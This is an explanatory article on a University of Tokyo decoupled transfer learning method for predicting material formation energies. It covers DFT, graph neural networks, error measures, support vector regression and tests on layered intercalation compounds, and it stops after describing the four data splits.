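# The University of Tokyo method for predicting material properties beyond the training data

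## What did the Tokyo researchers report, and what is needed to follow it?

Decoupled transfer learning is a machine-learning method for predicting the properties of materials that differ from those in the training data. Tasuku Sugiura and Teruyasu Mizoguchi developed it at the University of Tokyo's Institute of Industrial Science and published it in a journal in November 2026. First, neural networks already trained on another task turn a crystal's atomic structure into a long list of numbers. Then a much simpler statistical model uses those numbers to predict the property of interest. The usual practice is to train a single network to do both jobs at once. *Achieving Robust Extrapolation in Materials Property Prediction via Decoupled Transfer Learning* (Sugiura and Mizoguchi, 2026) reports that in one demanding test, the method's typical error was 68% lower than that of CGCNN, a widely used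 network of the usual kind. The test used alloys with energies outside the range of the training data, and the error was 0.881 electronvolts per atom (eV/atom, the standard unit for such energies), compared with 2.778 for CGCNN.

The two researchers posted a preprint on 20 February 2026 and published the journal article on 24 November in *PRX Intelligence* (volume 1, article 023019). *Teaching AI to Venture into Uncharted Chemical Territory* (Wanjek, 2026) lists the article as open access and names the funder as Green Technologies of Excellence (GteX), a programme of the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST). The institute issued a press release in November. The February preprint and the November coverage both give the headline figure of 68%. Mizoguchi's laboratory (溝口研究室) also included it on a poster, *人工知能で物質を設計する* ("Designing materials with artificial intelligence"), beside two sketches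 that distinguish the training range from the region beyond it.

### Formation energy and the cost of computing it

Most of the tests concern one property, formation energy. This is the energy gained or lost per atom when a compound forms from its pure elements:

$$E_{\text{form}} = \frac{E_{\text{compound}} - \sum_i n_i E_i}{N}$$

Here $E_{\text{compound}}$ is the energy of a piece of the compound with $N$ atoms, $n_i$ is the number of atoms of element $i$ in that piece, and $E_i$ is the energy per atom of that element in its pure form. For example, sodium metal and chlorine gas release about 411 kilojoules per mole of table salt when they combine, or 4.26 electronvolts for each pair of atoms, so the formation energy of salt is about −2.1 eV/atom. The sign is negative because the compound has less energy than the elements it came from.

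Chemists use formation energy as a first filter. A compound with a strongly positive formation energy would release energy by breaking down into its elements, so few people would spend months trying to make it. But the filter is rough. Diamond has a positive formation energy, about 0.02 eV/atom relative to graphite, the reference form of carbon, yet it lasts indefinitely at room temperature. And a compound with a negative formation energy can still break down into a mixture of other compounds with lower energy.

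Measuring a formation energy requires a sample, so for materials that nobody has made, researchers calculate it with density functional theory (DFT), the standard quantum-mechanical method for computing a material's properties. The input is a list of atoms and their positions. The electrons around those atoms obey an equation in which each electron's behaviour depends on all the others, and no computer can solve it exactly for a realistic crystal. DFT instead uses the electron density, which is how much of the electron cloud sits at each point in space, and an approximate term for the parts of the electrons' interaction that have no known exact formula. The program starts with a guessed density, calculates the electrical environment it would create, computes the density that electrons would adopt in that environment, and repeats until the two densities agree. Usually it then shifts the atoms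 slightly towards lower energy and repeats the whole cycle.

With standard methods, computing time grows roughly with the cube of the number of atoms, so a repeating unit twice as large takes about eight times as long. Mizoguchi's *Atomic structure and chemical bonding analysis using artificial intelligence* describes simulations based on quantum chemistry as time-consuming and offers AI as a way to speed up the analysis. A few hours for one crystal may be tolerable, but most groups could not spend that long on each of a million candidates. A trained model gives its estimate in a fraction of a second.

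Such a model reproduces DFT values, and the errors in the Tokyo work are measured against DFT. DFT formation energies commonly differ from laboratory measurements by about 0.1 eV/atom, so even a model with no error on these tests would still differ from experiment by about that much. An error of 0.881 eV/atom is a big improvement on 2.778, but it is far larger than that gap and still too large to determine whether a particular alloy is stable.

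The DFT values for training often come from the Materials Project, a public database of calculated structures and properties for well over 100,000 inorganic materials. Some are minerals and compounds that chemists know well, while others exist only as calculations. Because the database grows by dated releases, a researcher can train a model on an old release and test it on materials added later. Sugiura and Mizoguchi did this for alloys, using the 2018 and 2021 releases (MP18 and MP21).

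### From a crystal to a number

In mathematics, a graph is a set of points with links between some of them. A graph neural network (GNN) treats each atom of a crystal as a point and links it to its near neighbours. In table salt, for example, every sodium atom has six chlorine neighbours 2.82 ångströms away (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), and every chlorine atom has six sodium neighbours. For practical purposes a crystal repeats endlessly, so the program stores one small repeating block, and a link that leaves one side of the block re-enters on the opposite side.

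Each atom begins with a list of numbers that depends only on its element. The network then updates these lists over several rounds. In simplified form, one round looks like this:

$$v_i \leftarrow v_i + \sum_{j} f(v_i, v_j, d_{ij})$$

Here $v_i$ is the list for atom $i$, the sum runs over its neighbours $j$, and $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the two atoms. The function $f$ contains many adjustable numbers, called the network's weights. After one round, a sodium atom's list reflects the chlorine atoms around it, and after two rounds it also reflects the atoms around those chlorine atoms. After the last round, the network averages all the atoms' lists into one list for the whole crystal, called the feature vector. A final set of layers, written as a function $g$, turns the feature vector into the prediction.

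Training sets the network's weights. The program compares the network's predictions with the DFT values, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many thousands of times. In end-to-end training, it adjusts the weights in both $f$ and $g$, so the target property shapes the description of the crystal as well as the final step from description to number. Sugiura and Mizoguchi instead leave $f$ as it was after earlier training on other data and replace $g$ with a simple regression, a formula fitted to the feature vectors and the known property values. The CGCNN they compare against also started with weights from that earlier training, but they then adjusted it end-to-end on the formation energies.

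CGCNN stands for Crystal Graph Convolutional Neural Network, which Tian Xie and Jeffrey Grossman introduced in 2018. Its links carry only distances. *Beyond Structure* (2025) describes how designers later added the angles between bonds, which improved the description of the structure but made the networks slower, and more recently built the symmetries of crystals into the networks. The networks with built-in symmetries have the best results on ordinary tests of crystal property prediction. The 68% figure therefore comes from a comparison with a first-generation network that was eight years old when the journal article came out. The comparison still works as a test of the two-step idea, since one of the frozen networks in the Tokyo method is also a CGCNN, but it doesn't show how the method compares with the best network available in 2026.

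### Two ways of going beyond the data

Interpolation is prediction for cases similar to the known ones, and extrapolation is prediction for cases beyond them. The two are easy to distinguish with a single variable, but a crystal has many, and researchers have used "extrapolation" to mean different things. *Towards Extrapolation in Deep Material Property Regression* uses it only for property values beyond the range of the training data, because people searching for new materials want ones that outperform all those they have. A March 2026 JST news item on high-entropy alloys (mixtures of five or more elements in nearly equal shares) uses it for alloys containing elements absent from the training data. A material can meet either definition without meeting the other.

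Sugiura and Mizoguchi distinguish structural extrapolation from property extrapolation. Structural extrapolation is prediction for kinds of structure absent from the training data, with property values that stay within the training range, the interval between the lowest and highest values in the training data. Property extrapolation is prediction for materials with familiar kinds of structure but property values outside that range.

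Simple salts can illustrate both. Lithium, sodium, potassium, rubidium and caesium form twenty salts with fluorine, chlorine, bromine and iodine. At ordinary temperature and pressure, seventeen of them have the same structure as table salt, in which every atom has six nearest neighbours. Suppose a model trains on all of those seventeen except lithium fluoride (a real model would need far more examples). The measured formation energies in its training data then range from about −1.4 eV/atom for lithium iodide down to −3.0 eV/atom for sodium fluoride.

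Predicting the formation energy of caesium iodide would require structural extrapolation, because each of its atoms has eight neighbours, an arrangement that no salt in the training data has. Its formation energy, about −1.8 eV/atom, is within the training range. Lithium fluoride would require property extrapolation, because it has the same structure as table salt but a formation energy of about −3.2 eV/atom, lower than any in the training data. All four elements appear in other salts in the training data. If table salt itself had been held back for the test, predicting its energy would have been interpolation, because the training data would have included salts with the same structure and with energies both above and below its −2.1 eV/atom.

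Researchers usually test a model on a random share of the data held out from training. In materials science, this almost inevitably measures interpolation, because databases contain large families of closely related compounds and a random split leaves near relatives of most test materials in the training data. A model can score well on such a test and still predict very poorly for unfamiliar materials.

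A model tested on materials with an element or symmetry missing from its training data is not necessarily extrapolating. *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (2024) covers more than 700 tests in which models had to predict properties for chemical or structural groups left out of their training data. Even simple models, such as ensembles of decision trees, did well on most of the tests, because most of the supposedly new materials lay in regions of the models' feature space that the training data covered well. The poor results came from tests where the materials lay outside those regions.

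Property extrapolation is easier to verify because a value is either inside the range of the training data or outside it, but checking this requires knowing the true value. A researcher running a test can sort the materials by their true formation energies beforehand, but a chemist considering a new candidate doesn't know its formation energy and so can't tell whether it falls within the range.

### Measuring the error

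Three measures of error recur in this work. The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the misses, regardless of their direction. The root mean square error (RMSE) is the result of squaring each miss, averaging the squares and taking the square root. Both come out in eV/atom. The third measure, R², has no unit and compares the model with a very lazy rival that gives the average of the test values as its answer every time:

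$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{sum of the squared misses}}{\text{sum of the squared distances of the true values from their average}}$$

A perfect model scores 1, the lazy rival scores 0, and a model that does worse than the rival has a negative score.

The following made-up example has two test sets of four compounds each. The prediction errors are the same in both sets, and only the spread of the true values differs (all values in eV/atom).

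| Compound | True value, wide set | Prediction | True value, narrow set | Prediction | Miss in both sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.0 | −0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | +0.1 |
| B | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | −0.1 |
| C | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 | +0.1 |
| D | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.6 | −1.0 |

The MAE is (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 1.0) / 4, or about 0.33. For the RMSE, the squared errors are 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 and 1.00, which average 0.2575, and the square root of that is 0.51. If the model had also missed compound D by only 0.1, both measures would have been 0.1. Compound D supplies 97% of the sum of squares, so its error almost entirely determines the RMSE.

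R² differs greatly between the two sets, even though the model makes exactly the same misses in both, with squares that add up to 1.03. In the wide set, the squared distances of the true values from their average add up to 5.0, so R² is 1 − 1.03/5.0, or 0.79, which is fairly good. In the narrow set, those squared distances add up to only 0.8, so R² is −0.29, which is worse than guessing the average every time.

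When Sugiura and Mizoguchi tested their method on layered compounds, the RMSE for property extrapolation was 0.205 eV/atom, about twice the 0.099 for structural extrapolation. Yet R² was slightly higher for property extrapolation, at 0.975 against 0.969, because a test set made of extreme values is widely spread. R² is therefore a poor guide for comparing different tests, though it works well enough for comparing two models on the same test. Over the whole set of later alloys, the end-to-end CGCNN had an MAE of 0.356 eV/atom and an RMSE of 0.876 eV/atom. The wide gap suggests that most of the error came from a minority of very large misses. Its R² was −0.112, which is worse than predicting the average of the test values for every alloy, though that baseline has an unfair advantage because nobody could have known the average in 2018.

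The 68% is a reduction in root-mean-square error (RMSE), which gives large errors extra weight. It therefore mainly reflects the largest prediction errors, which are the ones at issue for alloys far outside the training range.

### What the institute claims and what it concedes

The release reached the general press on the day of publication. Europa Press's *Un enfoque robusto permite a la IA extrapolar a materiales no descubiertos* (2026) follows it closely. The central claim is that the method substantially improves how well machine-learning models extrapolate, with the 68% as evidence. The institute adds that users need no large-scale retraining or special equipment, because suitable pretrained networks are public and the regression tools are standard. It sees possible uses in batteries, catalysts, alloys and other inorganic materials.

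The headline figure of 68% is accurate, but it comes from the test with the largest gain. In the three extrapolation tests on layered compounds, Sugiura and Mizoguchi found reductions of 18%, 46% and 35% against the same network. The 68% applies to alloys with formation energies outside the range of the 2018 data, a condition that accounts of the work tend to omit. Wanjek states it exactly, but Europa Press mentions a demanding extrapolation test and then describes the alloys added up to 2021.

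Wanjek quotes Mizoguchi as saying that "more complexity is not the answer". An independent study, *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, partly supports this. It found that more training data or longer training helped little and sometimes did harm on tests that truly lay outside the training domain. But the Tokyo method is simple only in its second step. The first relies on three neural networks that other people had already trained on a very large dataset, and the preprint lists large-scale pretraining as the top priority for the field. The networks are public, but in the preprint Sugiura and Mizoguchi offer their own code and data only on request.

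The preprint makes a much bolder claim than the release. Its introduction says that all current approaches collapse beyond their training distribution, but the next paragraph acknowledges that linear models with physically meaningful inputs can extrapolate effectively, with the drawback that someone has to design those inputs anew for each problem. The release says that many deep-learning models struggle in this situation, which is more defensible.

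The institute says the method does well when new materials continue chemical or structural patterns already in the data, and becomes less reliable when they involve kinds of bonding or electronic behaviour with few examples there. Europa Press adds that researchers can identify these limits before they trust a model. That claim goes further than the evidence in the preprint, where Sugiura and Mizoguchi found the two weak groups, compounds based on graphite and on an yttrium oxide layer, by comparing predictions with the true values and looking at the largest errors.

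## How does the method work?

Nickel aluminide (NiAl), an alloy that engineers use in protective coatings for turbine blades, is simple enough to follow through the whole procedure. Its repeating block is a cube with edges of 2.89 ångströms that holds two atoms, nickel at the corner and aluminium at the centre. Suppose a chemist wants its formation energy (roughly −0.65 eV/atom) and has DFT values for a few thousand other alloys but not for this one. The procedure of Sugiura and Mizoguchi then runs as follows:

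1. Three pretrained networks, CGCNN, SchNet and DimeNet++, each process the structure, which consists of the shape of the block and the element and position of every atom. Each network produces one list of numbers for the nickel atom and another for the aluminium atom.
2. The program averages the two lists from each network, which leaves one list per network.
3. It joins the three averaged lists end to end into one long feature vector.
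4. It normalises the vector so that all its numbers vary over similar ranges.
5. A simple regressor, which the chemist has already fitted to the feature vectors and DFT values of the other alloys, turns the vector into a formation energy.

Because the networks' weights stay frozen, the chemist can run each structure through the networks once, store the vectors, and reuse them for every later regression, including regressions for other properties.

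Written as a formula, the second and third steps are:

$$h = \left[\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i^{\text{CGCNN}}\ ;\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i^{\text{SchNet}}\ ;\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i^{\text{DimeNet++}}\ \right]$$

Here $N$ is the number of atoms in the block, $v_i$ is a network's list for atom $i$, the semicolons mean "followed by", and $h$ is the joined vector. Averaging gives the same result whichever block is chosen. For example, eight NiAl cubes stacked into a larger cube have sixteen atoms but the same average, which is correct because the formation energy per atom is also the same. But it also dilutes the contribution of unusual atoms. One impurity among a hundred atoms supplies only 1% of the average, even if it strongly affects the property.

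Sugiura and Mizoguchi don't specify which kind of normalisation they used. The most common kind subtracts each number's average over the training data and divides by its standard deviation, a measure of spread. Normalisation is necessary because the three networks produce numbers on different scales, and the network with the largest numbers would otherwise dominate the regression.

### What each network measures

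The three networks describe a crystal's geometry in increasing detail.

CGCNN sorts the distance between two atoms into bins. In NiAl, every nickel atom has eight aluminium neighbours at 2.50 ångströms. If one bin ran from 2.4 to 2.6 ångströms, stretching the crystal by 2% would move these neighbours to 2.55 ångströms and leave them in the same bin. Many versions of the network count a distance mostly towards one bin and a little towards the next, so that even a small stretch changes the network's input.

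SchNet, which Kristof Schütt and colleagues developed for molecules and materials, uses a continuous function of distance instead. In simplified form, one round is:

$$v_i \leftarrow v_i + \sum_{j} v_j \odot W(d_{ij})$$

$W$ is a small neural network that turns the distance $d_{ij}$ to each neighbour $j$ into a list of multipliers, and $\odot$ means multiplying two lists number by number. Because $W$ varies smoothly, even a tiny change in distance slightly changes the result. This suits energies, which also vary smoothly as atoms move.

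Distances to near neighbours don't always determine a structure. In both a regular ring of six atoms and a pair of separate three-atom rings with the same bond length, every atom has two nearest neighbours at equal distances. A network that links only nearest neighbours and uses only distances would therefore describe the atoms in both cases identically. The angles differ, at 120 degrees in the six-atom ring and 60 degrees in the three-atom rings.

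DimeNet++, by Johannes Gasteiger and colleagues, includes these angles. It keeps a list of numbers for each link rather than for each atom. To update the link from atom $j$ to atom $i$, it combines the lists of the links that lead into $j$, weighting each according to the distances and the angle between that link and the one being updated. Including the angles takes more computing time because there are so many of them. In NiAl, each atom has 64 neighbours within six ångströms, so its links form 2,016 pairs, each with its own angle.

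Rotating the whole crystal doesn't change its distances and angles, so the feature vector doesn't change either. The three descriptions overlap heavily, since DimeNet++ also uses distances. Sugiura and Mizoguchi combined them, hypothesizing that this would give richer features than any single network, and they report that the combination of all three was the most robust.

### The task behind the pretrained weights

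All three networks got their weights from training on catalysis data. Chanussot, Das and colleagues (2020), in *The Open Catalyst 2020 (OC20) Dataset and Community Challenges*, describe 1,281,040 DFT relaxations, calculations that shift atoms step by step towards lower energy. In each one, a small molecule or fragment settles onto a solid surface. The group, mostly from Facebook AI Research and Carnegie Mellon University, wanted to speed up the search for renewable energy catalysts. They trained CGCNN, SchNet and DimeNet++ on the data as baselines for others to beat.

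To create an entry, their software picked one of 82 molecules and fragments made of hydrogen, carbon, nitrogen and oxygen. It then picked one of 11,451 stable materials from the Materials Project, cut a slab at least 7 ångströms deep from it, placed the molecule on top and left at least 20 ångströms of empty space above. Together, the slabs contain 55 elements. During the relaxation, the molecule and the top of the slab could move while the deeper atoms stayed fixed, to imitate a thick solid.

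The quantity of interest is the adsorption energy, the energy gained or lost when the molecule attaches to the surface:

$$E_{\text{ad}} = E_{\text{sys}} - E_{\text{slab}} - E_{\text{gas}}$$

$E_{\text{sys}}$ is the energy of the slab and molecule together, $E_{\text{slab}}$ is the energy of the relaxed slab alone, and $E_{\text{gas}}$ is the energy of the molecule alone as a gas.

Chanussot and colleagues set three tasks. In the first, a network receives a single arrangement of atoms, which may come from the middle of a relaxation, and predicts its adsorption energy and the force on every atom. In the second, it receives the starting arrangement and predicts where the atoms will end up. In the third, it receives the starting arrangement and predicts the final adsorption energy. The first task's training set has almost 134 million arrangements, compared with 460,328 for each of the other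 two.

The preprint doesn't specify which task the Tokyo group's networks were trained on. It mentions adsorption energies, which would fit either of the tasks that predict an energy. But it also mentions features learned from "millions of diverse structures", which suggests the task with energies and forces.

Predicting the formation energy of NiAl is a different problem. The crystal has no surface or empty space, so every atom has its full set of neighbours. The formation energy also depends on the energy that binds the solid together, but calculating an adsorption energy removes most of this by subtracting $E_{\text{slab}}$. An adsorption energy therefore gives little direct information about how strongly nickel and aluminium attract each other. Forces on the surface atoms give some, which is another reason it would help to know the task.

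OC20 also leaves out much of the chemistry in the later tests. For instance, it has no lithium, magnesium or fluorine, all of which occur in the layered compounds. Its slabs come only from materials with zero or negative formation energies, whereas the 68% figure is for alloys with strongly positive ones. Sugiura and Mizoguchi stress that the alloys themselves are absent from OC20, although some of its slabs may come from the same or closely related materials. According to them, the networks carry over information about structure, such as how many neighbours an atom has and how they are arranged, and the regressor has to learn how that structure relates to formation energy.

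### Ridge regression

Sugiura and Mizoguchi tried two regressors. Ridge regression is the simpler one, and it multiplies each number in the feature vector by a weight and adds up the results:

$$\hat{y} = b + \sum_{k=1}^{p} w_k x_k$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the predicted formation energy, $x_k$ is the $k$-th number in the normalised feature vector, $p$ is the length of the vector, $w_k$ is the weight for that number and $b$ is a constant. Fitting means finding the values of $w_k$ and $b$ that make the following sum as small as possible:

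$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2 + \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{p} w_k^2$$

The first part adds up the squared differences between the DFT value $y_i$ and the prediction $\hat{y}_i$ for each of the $n$ training crystals. The second part penalises large weights, and the researcher chooses $\lambda$ to set the strength of the penalty.

The penalty matters because many of the features are nearly copies of one another. Suppose two features are almost equal in every training crystal. Without a penalty, the fit could give one a weight of +1,000 and the other −999, and the two would nearly cancel on the training data. But if the features differed slightly in a new crystal, the prediction could be very wrong. The penalty discourages such large weights and favours weights of about 0.5 each.

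### Support vector regression

The main results come from support vector regression (SVR), which penalises misses differently. It minimises:

$$\frac{1}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2 + C \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max\left(0,\ |y_i - \hat{y}_i| - \varepsilon\right)$$

In this formula $\lVert w \rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared weights, as in the ridge penalty. Errors no larger than the tolerance $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) add no penalty, and beyond that the penalty grows linearly with the error. $C$ sets how heavily errors are penalized relative to large weights, so it works in the opposite direction to $\lambda$, and a high $C$ makes the model follow the training data more closely.

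With a tolerance of 0.02 eV/atom, SVR applies no penalty to an error of 0.01, a penalty of $0.08C$ to an error of 0.1 and a penalty of $0.98C$ to an error of 1.0. The last penalty is about 12 times the second. Ridge regression squares the errors, so its penalty for the largest error is 100 times that for the middle one. A few unusual crystals in the training data can therefore distort a ridge fit much more, and Sugiura and Mizoguchi did find SVR more robust to outliers. The kernel, which makes SVR nonlinear, may also have contributed.

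A kernel is a measure of similarity between two feature vectors. The Tokyo method uses the radial basis function (RBF) kernel:

$$K(x, x') = \exp\left(-\gamma \lVert x - x' \rVert^2\right)$$

$\lVert x - x' \rVert$ is the straight-line distance between the vectors $x$ and $x'$, and $\gamma$ (gamma) sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Two identical vectors have a similarity of 1, and two very distant ones have a similarity close to 0. The prediction for a new crystal with feature vector $x$ is then:

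$$\hat{y}(x) = b + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \beta_i K(x_i, x)$$

The fitting gives each training crystal $i$ a coefficient $\beta_i$ between $-C$ and $C$. The program compares NiAl's vector with that of every training alloy, multiplies each similarity by the alloy's coefficient and adds up the results. Training crystals that the model fits with an error smaller than the tolerance get a coefficient of zero and drop out of the sum. The others are the support vectors that give the method its name. The weights $w$ still exist in principle, in a transformed space with infinitely many dimensions, but the program never needs to calculate them.

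SVR can follow curved relationships and may have thousands of coefficients, but it is simpler to fit than a neural network. The function minimized during fitting has a single lowest point that a standard algorithm can find, whereas a neural network can end up with different weights depending on where its training started. According to the preprint, SVR can extrapolate because it is linear after the kernel transformation, provided that the new material isn't so far from the training data that its similarities to the training materials all approach zero.

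The value of $\gamma$ determines what "too far" means, but the preprint doesn't give it. The researchers used the SVR program in cuML, an Nvidia library that runs on graphics processors. By default, the program sets $\gamma$ to 1 divided by the product of the number of features and their variance. If the researchers kept that default and scaled every feature to a variance of 1, two training crystals picked at random would typically have a similarity of about $e^{-2}$, or 0.14. This fairly wide kernel would make each prediction draw on much of the training set rather than on a few similar crystals. With a much larger $\gamma$, the method would behave more like a lookup of the nearest known material.

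The kernel also limits the size of the training set, because fitting compares every pair of training crystals. In the random split of the layered compounds, each fit uses about 5,400 crystals, or roughly 29 million pairs, which a modern graphics processor can handle easily. A million crystals would make a trillion pairs. Ridge regression avoids this problem because its number of weights depends only on the length of the feature vector.

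### Choosing the settings

For each test, Sugiura and Mizoguchi first set the test materials aside. They then chose $C$ and $\varepsilon$ by four-fold cross-validation: they divided the remaining data into four parts, fitted the model on three, predicted the fourth, and repeated this until each part had been predicted once. They tried values of $C$ from 10 to 1,000 in five steps and values of $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 0.06 in increments of 0.02. If the five steps mean five values, that makes 20 combinations and 80 fits. They kept the combination with the lowest RMSE on the left-out parts.

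The final prediction for a test material is the average of the predictions from the four models fitted with those settings. Each model was trained on a different three-quarters of the data, so averaging partly cancels their individual errors.

In the tests of property extrapolation on familiar structures and in those on the later alloys, the validation parts were random samples of the remaining data. Their formation energies therefore lay within the same range as the rest, and the search selected settings that interpolate well. This is fair, because a chemist looking for unprecedented materials has no examples of them on which to tune the model. However, the procedure does not optimise extrapolation, so a different $C$ or $\gamma$ might have extrapolated better or worse with almost the same validation score.

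### The network trained end-to-end

Sugiura and Mizoguchi fine-tuned the comparison CGCNN, continuing its training from the OC20 weights. They used AdamW, a standard algorithm for adjusting weights, with batches of 32 crystals and an initial learning rate of 0.0001. The learning rate sets the size of each adjustment.

The researchers split the available data once, using three quarters for training and one quarter for validation. They halved the learning rate whenever the validation RMSE went two passes through the training data without improving, and stopped training after five such passes. Stopping early is a common precaution against overfitting, in which a network memorises its training examples and gets worse on others.

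Both models start from OC20, which makes the comparison fairer than one with an untrained network. But they differ in more than whether their weights stay frozen. The Tokyo method uses three networks instead of one and averages four fitted models instead of relying on one. Its main settings came from a systematic search, whereas the preprint reports only one set of training settings for the CGCNN. Averaging several models usually reduces error somewhat, but it would hardly explain a threefold gap.

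The supplement contains a closer comparison, a single frozen CGCNN combined with SVR. It covers the random split and the combined extrapolation test on layered compounds, as well as the later alloys. The preprint doesn't include a version that fine-tunes all three networks and averages their predictions, which would have shown how much of the advantage comes from having three networks.

### Earlier uses of pretrained features

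Mizoguchi's group first used pretrained networks in this way to cope with a lack of data, not to extrapolate. *Lightweight and high-precision materials property prediction using pre-trained Graph Neural Networks* (Nishio, Shibata and Mizoguchi, 2024) addresses cases where highly accurate quantum calculations, or calculations on large models, take too much computation to produce a big training set. The researchers worked with a small dataset of defective surfaces of graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. Their method was comparable in accuracy to a GNN trained from scratch and learned faster. The 2026 preprint takes its choice of networks from this work, along with the averaging of atoms' lists into one list per structure. An earlier conference abstract by the same three researchers, *Prediction of material properties for a small dataset*, describes fine-tuning a pretrained network, the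 approach now used for comparison.

Gupta, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) ran a much broader test in the United States. In *Structure-aware graph neural network based deep transfer learning framework*, they trained a network called ALIGNN on formation energies from the Materials Project, then transferred it to 115 other datasets covering properties of crystals, two-dimensional materials and organic molecules. For each dataset they tried both fine-tuning and feature extraction, and kept whichever had the lower validation error. The chosen model beat an ALIGNN trained from scratch on 104 of the 115 datasets.

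That count includes wins by either version of transfer, so it doesn't show how well frozen features work on their own. Transfer won on 42 of 46 properties in a large database of crystals, and the better version was fine-tuning for 27 of them and feature extraction for 15. On ten properties from smaller databases, transfer won every time, and feature extraction was the better version for eight. Freezing the network therefore seems to help mainly when there is little data for the new property, which makes sense because fine-tuning has to adjust many weights with few examples.

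Gupta and colleagues also differed from the Tokyo group in the second step, where they fed the extracted features into a 17-layer neural network. Their method was therefore decoupled but not simple. They also reported benefits for extrapolation, but their main tests used random splits and therefore mostly measured interpolation.

All the components of the Tokyo method existed before 2026. Materials scientists had been feeding pretrained graph features to lighter models since at least 2021, including in simulated searches for materials with property values beyond the training limits. Sugiura and Mizoguchi add tests that separate unfamiliar structures from extreme property values, and they compare the method directly with fine-tuning under those conditions. They also argue that end-to-end training is itself a cause of failed extrapolation.

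### What others can use

Anyone can download OC20, the three pretrained networks and the code for training them from the Open Catalyst Project, and cuML is free software. The Tokyo group shares its own code and prepared datasets only on request. However, the preprint cites earlier publications that describe the layered compounds, and it also cites a public release of the alloy data by the researchers who first used that data for this kind of test.

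A competent group could build something close to the method without help. To reproduce the published numbers, it would need details that the preprint leaves out: the kernel width, the ridge penalty, the type of normalisation, the layer of each network that supplies the features, and which pretrained weights were used. The choice of weights could matter a good deal, because the Open Catalyst Project has released several versions of the same networks, trained on different tasks and amounts of data.

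## How well does it predict layered compounds unlike those it was trained on?

Sugiura and Mizoguchi tested their method mostly on layered intercalation compounds, in which guest atoms, called intercalants, sit between the sheets of a layered host. Lithium-ion batteries depend on these compounds. When a battery charges, lithium moves into the graphite of one electrode until the graphite becomes LiC₆, with one lithium atom for every six carbon atoms. The other electrode is often LiCoO₂, which has lithium between sheets of cobalt oxide.

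### 188 parents and 48 guests

The dataset came from Mizoguchi's own laboratory. In *Unraveling the Stability of Layered Intercalation Compounds through First-Principles Calculations*, Kawaguchi, Shibata and Mizoguchi (2024) began with layered compounds that chemists had already made, most of which they found in the Materials Project. They used DFT to check that each host kept its layers without its guest atoms. Adding five known graphite structures gave them 188 parent structures. They then filled the guest positions of every parent with each of 48 elements in turn, giving 188 × 48 = 9,024 compounds.

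The hosts come in seven types. Graphite is the simplest. Two types have a sheet of metal atoms between two sheets of a non-metal. The six non-metal atoms around each metal atom form an octahedron in one type, such as NiO₂, and a triangular prism in the other, such as NbSe₂. Another three types have equal numbers of atoms of two elements, and the last consists of metal carbides and nitrides. Kawaguchi, Shibata and Mizoguchi (2024), in *Band structure database of layered intercalation compounds with various intercalant atoms*, count 22 structure types in all, because guests can occupy different positions and the sheets can stack in different orders.

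Most of the 9,024 compounds exist only as calculations. Some will never be made, such as those with francium as the guest, because francium's longest-lived isotope has a half-life of 22 minutes. Kawaguchi and colleagues deliberately included unstable combinations to learn what makes a compound unstable as well as what makes it stable. Including them is useful for testing extrapolation because it gives the dataset extreme formation energies at both ends of the range.

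Standard DFT poorly describes the weak forces between the sheets, so Kawaguchi and colleagues compared several corrections on graphite compounds with known dimensions. The one they chose reproduced the measured distance between carbon sheets with an average error of 0.9%. They then let the atoms and the repeating block of every compound relax before computing its final energy.

Sugiura and Mizoguchi don't specify whether their networks received these relaxed structures or the unrelaxed starting ones. The difference matters to anyone hoping to save computing time, because relaxing a new compound takes a DFT calculation that already gives the energy.

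### Why the host has to be new

The formation energy of such a compound splits neatly into a part for the host and a part for the guest's entry into it. From the definitions that Kawaguchi and colleagues use, it follows that:

$$N\,E_{\text{form}} = n\,E_{\text{form}}^{\text{host}} + E_{\text{int}}$$

$N$ is the number of atoms in one formula unit of the compound, and $n$ is the number of those atoms that belong to the host, so LiCoO₂ has $N = 4$ and $n = 3$. $E_{\text{form}}^{\text{host}}$ is the formation energy per atom of the empty host. $E_{\text{int}}$ is the intercalation energy, the energy gained or lost when the guest moves from its pure form into the host.

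All 48 compounds made from one parent share the same host term. Within a single host, Kawaguchi and colleagues could express the intercalation energy as a linear function of the guest ion's radius and its free energy of formation in water, although the fit was much better for some hosts than for others. It is therefore easy for a model trained on a few dozen guests in a host to predict the energy for another guest in that host. If a researcher picks a fifth of the compounds at random for testing, about 38 of the 48 compounds from each parent remain for training and validation.

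A hard test requires holding back every compound with a given host from training. This is straightforward with the layered dataset, which labels every compound's host and guest. It is difficult with a general database like the Materials Project, which doesn't label which compounds are closely related. Researchers often group materials in such databases by the similarity of their computed features, but materials with similar features don't always have similar structures.

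Some of the 188 parents share a host composition and differ only in how their layers stack. Graphite alone supplies five parents, and hence 240 compounds. For the seven graphite compounds that Kawaguchi and colleagues checked against experiment, the arrangement chemists had reported was on average within 0.0059 eV per formula unit (less than 0.001 eV/atom) of the most stable calculated one. If the training data included a guest in one graphite arrangement and the test included the same guest in another, a model could do well by nearly copying the answer. To prevent this data leakage, in which information about the test reaches the model during training, Sugiura and Mizoguchi merged the parents by host composition into 139 groups and never split a group between training and test.

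### The four splits

Sugiura and Mizoguchi divided the same compounds in four ways:

- Random: a fifth of the compounds, picked by chance, form the test set. This measures interpolation.
- Unseen hosts: about a fifth of the data forms the test set, in whole composition groups, so no host in the test appears in training. This measures structural extrapolation.
- Extreme energies: every compound with a formation energy of −1.7 eV/atom or lower, or 0.1 eV/atom or higher, goes into the test set. This measures property extrapolation.
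- Combined: if any compound in a composition group has a formation energy of −2.6 eV/atom or lower, or 0.4 eV/atom or higher, the whole group goes into the test set. This is meant to measure both kinds of extrapolation at once.

For the two splits that hold back whole hosts, the researchers also used separate hosts for training and validation, so the search favored settings that gave better predictions for new hosts.

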